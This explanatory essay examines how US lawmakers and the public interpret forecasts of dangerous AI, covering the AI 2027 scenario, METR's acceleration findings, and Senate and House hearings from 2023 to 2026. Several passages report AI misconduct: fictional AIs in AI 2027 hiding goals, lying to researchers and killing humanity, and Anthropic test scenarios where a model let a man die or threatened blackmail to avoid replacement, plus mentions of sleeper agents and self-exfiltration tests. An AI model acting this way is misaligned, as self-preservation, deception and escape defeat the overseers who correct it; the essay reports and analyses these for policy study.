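# How lawmakers and the public interpret forecasts of dangerous AI

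## What AI takeoff forecasts claim and how they reach lawmakers

AI takeoff forecasts are claims about when artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do the work of the people who build it, how fast its abilities will grow after that, and whether people will still be in control. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine", as CBS News noted in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Since 2023, researchers, company heads and campaigners have taken such claims to legislatures, often while asking for new laws.

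On September 30, 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that companies had about a 50 percent chance of automating AI research by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now runs a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project. Based on that forecast, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) asked for far more transparency from the companies and a cut in the share of computing power they spend on AI research, from around half to roughly a tenth. Nobody could check the forecast at the hearing. The senators had to work out what event it described, how much weight to give it beside other witnesses' numbers, and whether a 50 percent chance of that event justified either request.

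Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of building better AI systems. If the better systems then do this research better still, researchers call the process recursive self-improvement. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and it may be fast or slow. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, and no such system exists yet. Definitions of superintelligence vary. A petition by the Future of Life Institute, a group that wants its development halted, describes it as outperforming all humans "on essentially all cognitive tasks", while Kokotajlo told the senators it must also be faster and cheaper than people.

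A forecast is a claim about the future with a probability, a date or both. A timeline is a forecaster's estimate of when a stated AI capability will arrive. A scenario is a detailed story of one way events could go, and it need not be likely as a whole. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates timelines from takeoff, which people often conflate. He distinguishes the belief that AI will soon automate AI research from the belief that progress will then keep accelerating, which depends on whether the feedback loop is strong enough to speed up progress even with a fixed supply of computing power. In November 2026, Davidson updated strongly toward the first belief and only moderately toward the second.

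### The forms a forecast takes

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo published in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it readable. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that focuses on AI that is good at AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 lets it make algorithmic progress 50 percent faster, so a week of research with AI yields as much as a week and a half without it. This figure excludes gains from adding more computing power, which *AI 2027* estimates at about half of all progress. In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace. Each model helps build the next, AI takes over coding and then research, and by the end of that year it surpasses all humans at all tasks. Meanwhile, China steals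 a model, and OpenBrain's systems develop their own goals and hide them.

The story splits into two endings when researchers discover that the AI has been lying to them about work that could expose it. In the "race" ending, the company keeps going because China is only months behind. The US government uses the AI throughout the military and the administration, and once there are enough robots that the AI no longer needs people, it kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the government pools the country's computing power and brings in outside researchers, who switch to a design whose reasoning people can read. They build a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of executives and officials, which happens to use its power mostly well.

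Kokotajlo and his co-authors hedged *AI 2027* more than its reputation suggests. They described the scenario as one of many possible futures and said their forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. They thought the climb during 2027 could plausibly go about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from some ten weeks to five years. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year, and that their median years, by which they gave a 50 percent chance of arrival, were somewhat later. Alexander's launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving the AI's goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. On that recollection, the whole scenario had at most a one-in-five chance of coming true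 as written, because a story can be no more probable than its least probable part.

In expert surveys, by contrast, researchers ask many AI scientists the same questions and report the middle answer. The most cited example is a 2023 survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in a journal in 2025. Policy readers often meet it through summaries such as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organization RAND. Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models did the primary drafting, with people directing and checking. They warn that changing how a survey frames the question, while keeping the definition the same, can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

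A forecasting panel is smaller and questions the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one made up of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. It asks them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI able to do most valuable work at least as well as people. Because definitions of AGI vary, the institute sets one before anyone answers.

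Some forecasters measure a trend and assume it will continue. The trend that mattered most in late 2026 came from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded on November 5 that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times. A day after METR published, Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) extrapolated that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and had not seen the full text.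 She called her own extrapolation naive. It depends heavily on the compounding assumption, and outsiders can't tell how reasonable that assumption is because Anthropic had blacked out the most important evidence, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

The heads of AI companies tend to make imprecise predictions. By April 2025, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all said that AGI would come within five years. Anthropic went further and expected "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but has to work out what would count as fulfilling it and considers that outcome unlikely.

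The shortest form is the one-sentence statement, such as the one the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published in May 2023. It called for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction is one of two kinds of existential risk, and the other is a permanent loss of human control over the future. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement includes no date or probability, so strictly it isn't a forecast, and this is probably also why people who disagreed about both could sign it.

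### How far apart the forecasts are

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) replaced Kokotajlo's September figure six weeks later, on November 10. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they moved their dates forward, mainly because of METR's findings. They forecast two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than have the world's best human team with no AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. A week later Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but thought it was too large.

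| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | "likely" during 2027 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | not restated |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | under 50% during 2027, "but not so far under" | none |
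| Kokotajlo, September 2026 | Automation of the whole AI research process | about 50% by the end of 2028 | none |
| Cotra, November 2026 | Superintelligence | within a year, on a naive extrapolation | that the acceleration compounds |
| Survey of AI researchers in 2023, via Sarma and colleagues | Machines outperform humans at every task | median year 2047 | none given |
| Same survey | Full automation of labor | median year 2116 | none given |

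The dates run from 2027 to 2116, but they are for different milestones. The last two rows come from a single survey, and their medians are 69 years apart, even though one would expect a machine that beats people at every task to be capable of every job. Kokotajlo's forecasts also refer to different milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives his April 2026 median as mid-2028, and in September he told the Senate "about 50%" by the end of 2028. A staff member comparing the two might conclude that his forecast had moved back by half a year. But the April date was for an Automated Coder, which would automate software, only a part of research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI for which a company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding.

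A forecast's conditions matter as much. Cotra's extrapolated year applies only if the acceleration compounds, and the AI Futures forecast of 2027 applies only if nobody deliberately slows development by much. If a government took the AI Futures forecast seriously and ordered a slowdown, that condition would no longer hold, so a later arrival would not show that the forecast was wrong.

Mowshowitz and AI Futures can be compared directly because they are talking about the same milestone in the same year. AI Futures calls it "likely", which presumably means more than 50 percent, and Mowshowitz is below that. He also worries that people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. AI Futures gives some reasons for caution too. It published in a hurry in November and said there might be errors in the modeling. Its separate methods put the arrival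 of the Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. In August, less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive model had given under 4 percent to the speed-up that it now infers from METR's work. The world may well have moved faster than anyone expected, but a model that gave the speed-up such low odds is not an obvious one to rely on.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam says he thinks the trend lines themselves are wrong. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks that staff give to AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems complete with 80 percent success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's earlier trend implied. Naam argues that benchmarks favor tidy tasks that a computer can grade, while real work is messy. The objection is serious, but he concedes that he has little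 or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

Forecasts of harm require more assumptions than forecasts of automated research. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The physicist Max Tegmark put the chance that humanity loses control in the next few decades at well over 50 percent if the race continues "completely unfettered". In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, gave roughly even odds of an AI takeover if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes people will do better than that. To get from a date for automated research to any of these numbers,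 a listener also has to believe that takeoff would be fast, that the resulting systems would pursue goals nobody intended, and that nobody would stop them in time.

### How the forecasts reach lawmakers

Testimony is the most visible way forecasts reach lawmakers, and local lawmakers now hear it too. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that on October 5, 2026, former insiders told the New York City Council they feared a loss of control over AI, while four companies could not say how large the risk was. One witness warned that safety fixes might be "duct tape that will fall off later", words Kokotajlo had used in the Senate five days before.

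Closed briefings leave less of a record. Senator Bernie Sanders planned one for senators of both parties on September 16, with Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). Staff work leaves even less of a record. Staff write members' questions and draft their bills, so a document like the RAND report, which addresses several of its recommendations to Congress, may reach a member as one paragraph in a memo. Officials can also take part in tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis in the roles of governments and companies. Players encounter the forecast as a series of decisions and may never discuss how probable the crisis was.

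Members of Congress see forecasts in the news and on social media, as the public does. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a thread of warnings on X, Senator Ted Cruz said he had read all of it and it reminded him of Elon Musk telling him on a podcast that the odds of AI destroying humanity were "10-20%". International Business Times Australia reported Cruz's remarks in *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Cruz's retelling of Musk's estimate gave no date by which this might happen. Headlines tend to include a forecast's date but omit its probability. For example, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) appeared in the defense trade press under the line that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year".

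Advocacy groups pass on other people's forecasts as well as their own. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, said on TVW's public-affairs program *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median surveyed AI researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The program also presented the view of Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, that such fears are overblown and that centralized control of AI is the bigger danger.

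These routes overlap more than they appear to. Cotra thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her extrapolation, Redwood Research's author thanked all three, and Sarma and colleagues thanked Cotra and Kokotajlo. This is normal in research and probably improves the work. But a senator who hears of an early date at a hearing, in a briefing and in the newspaper may have heard one small group's forecast three times, and in November 2026 much of that forecast was based on a single, partly redacted study.

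Evidence of how lawmakers and the public interpret the forecasts comes in several kinds. Hearing transcripts, bills and votes record what a member said or did, sometimes with the forecast named. They don't record belief, and a senator who quotes a probability may have wanted the bill anyway. News coverage shows which parts of a forecast were available to readers, but is weak evidence of which parts they took in. A poll measures agreement with a particular wording, not salience, the weight people give an issue when nobody prompts them. In an experiment, researchers assign people at random to different messages, so they can establish that a message, or its framing (the aspect it makes stand out), changed the answers. The participants are usually members of the public and seldom legislators. It is hardest to establish that a forecast caused a law, because that takes a document or an official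 naming the forecast as a reason, ideally from before the decision.

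## United States Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 and 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings under the title "Oversight of AI". Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired them, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. The hearings covered general rules for AI, principles for regulation, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of former insiders, so forecasts of dangerous AI were only part of the discussion. Twenty-one witnesses testified over about 15 hours. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines all six hearings for beliefs about AI that industry put forward and senators then took up.

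### A thematic analysis of the six hearings

Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented. She then picked out statements from the testimony, mostly about three lines long, and grouped them into themes, a procedure called coding. She drew on the sociologist Steven Lukes's account of a kind of power that works by shaping what people take their own interests to be, and on the political theorist Langdon Winner's argument that general beliefs about technology affect how people govern new technologies.

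She found three shared understandings. The first is that AI could bring tremendous benefits, such as curing cancer or helping with climate change. The second is that AI is inevitable, so nobody can do much to limit it. The third, which she calls "AI nationalism", is that American companies are building a technology that carries American values and that they must stay ahead of China. In her view, all three depend on unproven claims about the future and draw attention away from present harms such as scams, discrimination and energy use.

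Leach says the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and in one place she counts ten of sixteen. But her list has 21 names. Eight have only the industry label, three combine it with academia or research, and two had left the industry. The industry's share is therefore 38 to 62 percent, depending on how many of the last five are counted. The rest were mainly academics and people from the media business. No witness came from a labor union or an institute that specializes in biological weapons, although jobs and bioweapons were among the dangers senators raised.

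Her method also has limits. She gives no counts and coded alone, so readers can't tell how common each understanding was or whether a second coder would have found the same three. She was also looking for industry's framing of the public interest, so it is less surprising that she found it. None of the examples she quotes comes from the sixth hearing, where former employees of OpenAI and Google testified and where one would most expect to hear other framings.

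The transcripts of the first two hearings also weaken her case about benefits. She quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who valued AI that matches human abilities at at least $14 quadrillion, but his next sentence was about Alan Turing's warning that machines would take control. She quotes Senator Dick Durbin listing benefits, but he immediately added that the danger was profound too. She quotes Blumenthal on curing cancer as evidence that senators drop witnesses' hedges, but her quotation stops just before his own hedge, in which he calls these uses "potentially productive". He had just remarked that the hearing had hardly discussed them.

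The comparison supports her point about inevitability much more strongly. In July 2023 Blumenthal said he didn't think a pause in AI development was going to happen. Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who both testified that day, had signed an open letter asking for one, and no senator asked them why. In May Senator Cory Booker had said there was no way to put "this genie in the bottle". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told him that there were more genies to come, and that nobody had yet built machines that could improve themselves. That was the closest the first hearing came to discussing recursive self-improvement. Booker said "Understood" and then asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about his company's nonprofit structure.

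Leach goes too far when she says that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider limiting the companies' power. Altman asked for an agency that could grant and revoke licenses for the most capable systems, and by July Blumenthal had included licensing in his list of proposed rules. One can doubt that either of them would have followed through.

The larger gap is that none of her three understandings covers catastrophe, although extinction came up in both of these hearings.

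### Blumenthal and Altman, May 16, 2023

Blumenthal opened the first hearing by playing a software clone of his voice reading a text written by ChatGPT. He then said that "perhaps the biggest nightmare" for him was a new industrial revolution that would put millions out of work. During his questioning, he read out Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then told Altman, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern about employment.

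The sentence Blumenthal had just read doesn't mention jobs, and it is hard to see how unemployment would threaten humanity's existence. Blumenthal offered his reading as a guess, and Altman could easily have corrected it, but he gave a long answer about jobs. He expected a significant effect that was hard to predict. He called GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, "a tool, not a creature" and said it was good at tasks but not at whole jobs. He was also optimistic about the jobs of the future. He didn't say what his biggest nightmare was. Christina Montgomery of IBM then talked about retraining workers.

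Marcus brought the question back, although he had said a minute earlier that people weren't that close to AGI and suggested it might take 50 years. He said he didn't think Altman's worst fear was employment, that Altman had never told the senators what it was, and that they ought to find out. Altman replied that his worst fear was that the field would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong". He named no mechanism, gave no date, and didn't repeat the word "existence". Blumenthal thanked him and hoped the rest of the industry would follow his example. Hawley spoke next and asked about elections.

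The senator's paraphrase weakened Altman's warning, and Altman's own reply weakened it further. Altman had reasons to prefer the milder version, so the senator's limited understanding of the technology may not fully explain this. He was asking Congress to regulate future systems while selling a current one, and he told the senators that the benefits of the tools he had released vastly outweighed the risks.

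Later in the same hearing, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses to assume that there was likely a "berserk wing" of the AI community that could, on purpose or by accident, use AI "to kill all of us", and to propose two or three specific reforms. Altman suggested a licensing agency, outside audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Kennedy kept the possibility of extinction but attributed it to reckless people using AI, while Altman's test is for an AI system that escapes the control of the people running it.

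Timing got less attention. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was mainly for the approach to AGI, which might take a long time. She agreed that AGI could do major harm and asked what a regulatory scheme would look like, but not when it would have to be ready.

Ten weeks later, Bengio told the subcommittee that Altman had said the technology "could go terribly wrong". This time the paraphrase came from an expert, and it was stronger than Altman's own warning.

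### Amodei's biological forecast, July 25, 2023

By the second hearing, Blumenthal was talking about extinction himself. The Center for AI Safety had published its statement on extinction between the two hearings, but nothing he said shows that it changed his mind. He told the three witnesses that people in Connecticut kept using the word "scary", and that the image of an out-of-control machine that might create pandemic viruses held their attention. He complimented the witnesses by saying that their written testimony reinforced these nightmares.

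Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the most specific forecast of the day. He divided the risks of AI into short-term ones such as bias and misinformation, medium-term ones from people misusing systems that are good at science, and long-term ones from systems that act on their own. He spent his opening remarks on the medium-term risks. He said that Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months, and that some steps in making a biological weapon required knowledge that people couldn't find on Google or in textbooks. AI in 2023 could fill in some of these steps, he said, but "incompletely and unreliably". He said a straightforward extrapolation to the systems he expected in two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing steps, which would enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. He asked Congress to secure the supply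 chain for AI chips and models, require safety tests before release, and pay for research on how to test.

Blumenthal restated the forecast in his opening statement, before Amodei had delivered it. He said that "a number of you" had put the timeline at two years for some of the most severe biological dangers, and that it might be shorter. In the witnesses' spoken remarks, only Amodei gave such an estimate, and he said two to three years each time. Later Blumenthal said he thought all three witnesses agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away", though none of them had said that in the hearing. Amodei's estimate was for when AI could help with biological weapons, and he thought truly autonomous systems would take longer, though perhaps not much longer. Bengio had said that human-level AI could be "within a few years or decades", and he now repeated that there was a lot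 of uncertainty and that it could take a couple of decades. Russell had given no date. In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's second *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) volume, Blumenthal thanks Bengio and asks Russell for his comments without returning to the timeline.

Leach argues that senators leave out the witnesses' uncertainty when they talk about benefits. Here Blumenthal left it out when talking about dangers, and he also applied a date given for one milestone to another. Confusing the milestones matters more than shortening an estimate by a year. A safety test for help with biological weapons might not protect against a superhuman system, and a government that expects both in two years would have to prepare for them at the same time.

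The other senators took different things from Amodei's testimony. Hawley took up the recommendation on supply chains and asked where companies make AI chips, whether to ban Chinese components and what an invasion of Taiwan would do. Amodei connected this to his forecast, saying that the frightening applications were two to three years off, while moving chip factories to the United States would take more like five to seven. Hawley then asked about workers in Kenya who had been paid an average of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour to screen violent material for ChatGPT. Senator Amy Klobuchar asked about fake political videos and phone scams. When Russell told her that a social media platform had negotiated with his team over data for three years and then pulled out, she treated the forecast date as a general reason to hurry, replying that "we don't really have 3 years to spare on AI".

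Nobody asked Amodei how likely a "substantial risk" was or how he had done his extrapolation. Blumenthal came closest when he asked near the end who should do the testing. He said that Anthropic had used leading biosecurity experts, while another company had apparently used graduate students. This mattered because a forecast of this kind is only as reliable as the tests it starts from. Amodei agreed that testers needed a high level of expertise. When Hawley asked what Congress should do right away, Amodei gave Congress a deadline, saying that for biological risks he would "really target 2025, 2026", with some chance of 2024.

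### How the biological forecast turned out

Amodei's forecast of two to three years pointed to the period from July 2025 to July 2026. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological and similar weapons, though it had not confirmed this. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The timing fits the forecast well, but Amodei had predicted a substantial risk that AI would supply every missing step, which is a stronger claim than being unable to rule out significant help. Both companies were also judging their own products, and Amodei runs Anthropic.

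The best experimental evidence points weakly the other way. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks like those needed to build a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the core sequence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested beginners using models from the start of the period Amodei's forecast covered, so it is weak evidence of what later models could do for a trained biologist.

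Amodei gave no probability and didn't say how many "many more actors" meant, so his forecast is hard to score. An AI that could reliably guide beginners through the whole process would have confirmed it, but in the mid-2025 trial beginners mostly failed with or without AI. The risk he described may still have been substantial. The forecast holds up fairly well as a reason to build a testing system by 2025, because by then the companies' own tests could no longer rule out the danger. It holds up less well as a prediction that large numbers of people would soon be able to make these weapons.

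### Comparisons with familiar things

Senators had little experience with forecasts like these, so they repeatedly turned to more familiar problems. Most of those who spoke in May compared AI with social media. Several said Congress had acted too late on social media and had protected the companies with Section 230, a law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. The comparison conveyed the danger of delay and raised the question of who should be liable for harm, and by July Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced a bill to deny AI companies that shield. But it didn't convey the need to act before the first disaster. The harms of social media built up in public over years, and families could at least try to sue, whereas a lawsuit would come much too late if an AI system helped someone start a pandemic. Altman objected to the comparison for a different reason, saying that a person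 using ChatGPT is not broadcasting to anyone.

Senators also compared AI to nuclear technology, which was closer in scale to the forecast dangers. Hawley wondered whether AI would be like the printing press or the atom bomb, and Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license. Graham's comparison implies that a private company may need permission before it builds something dangerous. But regulators can license a reactor because engineers understand it. Russell told the July hearing that the safety standard for reactors had gone from one major core accident in 10,000 years to one in 10 million years, thanks to a real scientific understanding of materials and designs. He said the understanding of AI was in its infancy. Software is also much easier to copy than uranium. Durbin noted that, unlike with AI, the American government had been involved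 in nuclear research from the start.

Booker preferred to compare AI to cars, which rid New York of horse manure but went on to kill tens of thousands of people a year. Several federal agencies regulate cars, so he saw no reason to leave AI unregulated. Amodei also used cars and airplanes to argue for testing AI. The comparison makes regulation sound normal and allows for a technology that is both useful and deadly. But it leaves out that regulators learned from crashes, which society survived. Amodei admitted that regulators had learned this way when he compared AI testing to the first years of flight, when people could not tell which big machines would fall.

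The comparison with jobs, which Blumenthal had put to Altman, still described a large disruption, but one that would harm senators' constituents. It left out extinction and the loss of control. Marcus's answer suggests why people so easily conflate these dangers with job losses. He thought AGI would replace a large fraction of human jobs, so a forecast of AGI is partly a forecast about employment. But a government can retrain or support workers, and neither measure helps if people lose control of the systems.

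Hawley also spoke of "control", but in a different sense from Russell, who had just spent a decade on how people can keep power over entities more powerful than they are. Hawley's "true nightmare" was a world in which two or three corporations controlled AI and became governments unto themselves. His worry is serious, and the remedies for the two problems partly overlap, since rules for a handful of companies would help with both. But breaking up the largest companies would spread power more widely and might also leave more developers to watch, a tradeoff Altman mentioned when Booker asked him about market concentration.

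The comparisons still have some use. Senators have to explain their votes to people who have never heard of recursive self-improvement, and nuclear licensing is at least a place to start. But each comparison also suggests a remedy, which may address only the part of the forecast that fits the comparison.

### What the transcripts can and can't show

A transcript is good evidence of how senators interpreted a forecast in public, and it also shows which questions nobody asked. Summaries are a poor substitute because their writers choose what matters to them. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) praised a "substantive discussion of existential risks". The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) described Hawley's questions at the same hearing as being about Big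 Tech, supply chains and the offshoring of jobs. Both summaries are accurate, but either one alone gives a very incomplete picture of the hearing.

We can't infer from the senators' questions which danger they thought was greatest, because they had seven minutes each and often asked about work they were already doing. Klobuchar, who chaired the committee responsible for elections, asked about elections, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked about songwriters. Blumenthal mentioned that Altman and IBM had met the senators privately, and he referred to an earlier talk with Amodei about biological testing. He may have understood the forecasts better than his questions suggest, or he may have asked questions he could already answer so that the answers would be on the record.

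Senator Richard Blumenthal also wanted the hearings to lead to legislation. In September 2023, he said that the first three "have to be seen as a means" to that end, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. He had opened the July hearing by saying he had already concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency for AI. When he then said superhuman AI was a couple of years away, he may have misunderstood the witnesses, believed the shorter date for reasons of his own, or picked the date that best supported his bill. The transcript is consistent with all three explanations, and telling them apart would require his staff's briefing notes or an interview in which somebody asked him.

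## Congressional hearings and briefings of 2025 and 2026

In spring 2025, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told a House Judiciary subcommittee that the heads of the leading AI companies claimed they would probably reach AGI within two to five years, according to the testimony CSET published. Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, quoted Altman in a footnote as saying publicly that AGI would probably arrive during the current president's term. Two years earlier, in May 2023, Altman had given the Senate no date for AGI.

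Toner also quoted Amodei, who thought 2026 or 2027 most likely, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said three to five years. Company heads have a conflict of interest in making such forecasts, since an early date can help them raise money. Toner allowed for this by describing the dates as claims, noting that top researchers outside the companies shared the view, and saying that AI of this kind would transform the economy and politics even if the dates were too optimistic. She concluded that the government had an interest in protecting the companies' trade secrets and in monitoring what they were building, and a member could accept both conclusions while doubting all of the dates.

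Altman had also moved away from his 2023 request for a licensing agency. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, he said it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release, according to an account that Mowshowitz quotes in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. Mowshowitz thought most of the senators also opposed regulation.

### "Algorithms and Authoritarians", June 25, 2025

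The House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party heard a more specific forecast the following month. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told its members that "powerful AI", which he likened to a country of geniuses in a data center, "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". He sounded more certain later in the hearing, when Representative Darin LaHood asked him about a moratorium on state AI laws and he said that the end of 2026 "is when we expect truly transformative technology to arrive". *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), the official transcript, records both statements. Clark gave no probability and didn't specify what would count as transformative, so the forecast is hard to score even now that late 2026 has come. Another witness, the defense strategist Thomas Mahnken, had told the members that it was difficult, if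 not impossible, to predict how the competition over AI would develop.

The third witness was Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He said the United States was in two races, one against China for commercial and military advantage and the other toward superintelligence. He described the second as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such a system no matter who built it. He gave no date. He asked for a classified program to test for loss of control, and for a narrow dialogue with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent.

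Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, had already put the two races together in his opening statement. He played a clip, which he said came from *The Matrix*, of the last humans fighting "a rogue AI army" that had escaped human control, and described this as a form of AGI. He then said that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us at every turn". It isn't clear whether "which" refers to China or to AGI. The United States has a reason to build AGI first if China would control its own, but building it first doesn't help if nobody could control it. Krishnamoorthi seems to have seen this, because he next said that nobody should release American or Chinese AI until they knew it was safe, and he promised a bill to that effect. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Mowshowitz despaired of the clip, which he says wasn't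 from *The Matrix*, but agreed with the conclusion.

Krishnamoorthi also asked about a recent Anthropic experiment in which an AI system called Alex could avoid being replaced by letting a fictional man called Kyle die. He asked Clark to confirm that Alex "chose to save itself and, essentially, kill the human". Clark replied that models sometimes took such actions in extreme test scenarios. Krishnamoorthi restated this without the qualifications, saying "So the answer is yes", and Clark said "Correct".

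Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, brought up a related test that Clark had described earlier. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude access to a fictional company's emails, which implied that an executive was about to replace Claude and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Dunn asked whether he should worry about AI using his bank information against him. Clark said no, because companies publish this research. Mowshowitz points out that this doesn't explain why Dunn shouldn't worry. Dunn then asked about "sleeper agents", models that behave normally for months before a hidden behavior activates. Clark thought testing for them would take about a month, and Dunn replied that he wasn't sure he felt a lot better.

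Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, came closest to the idea of takeoff. He noted that nobody writes each rule a modern AI system follows, and said that AI would soon be able to do its own research and development. Clark called for more research and said that nobody would want a model capable of blackmail to design its successor. Moran then asked which red line the Chinese must not cross, and Beall named automated AI research, the central step in most takeoff forecasts. Moran's question was about China, but American companies were also pursuing automated AI research, as Kokotajlo would tell the Senate 15 months later.

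Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, called superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now" and asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems. She also asked whether a loss of control by any state, "including our own", could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. The witnesses couldn't answer because she had used most of her time on two other subjects.

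Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked about requiring outside checks of the companies' safety standards. Clark said it was too early to decide, because the government and the companies first had to agree on tests. Ideally, he said, they would do so within a year, before powerful AI arrived. His forecast implied a deadline for designing the tests, but he left open whether companies would have to take them.

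### The House roundtable of April 16, 2026

Ten months later, a House Oversight subcommittee invited executives, academics and advocates to a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Anthropic had recently limited access to a new model, Mythos, because of its apparent ability to hack banks and government agencies. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", the Associated Press reported. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI would kill people, but that the government should seriously fund safety research because too little is known about how the models work.

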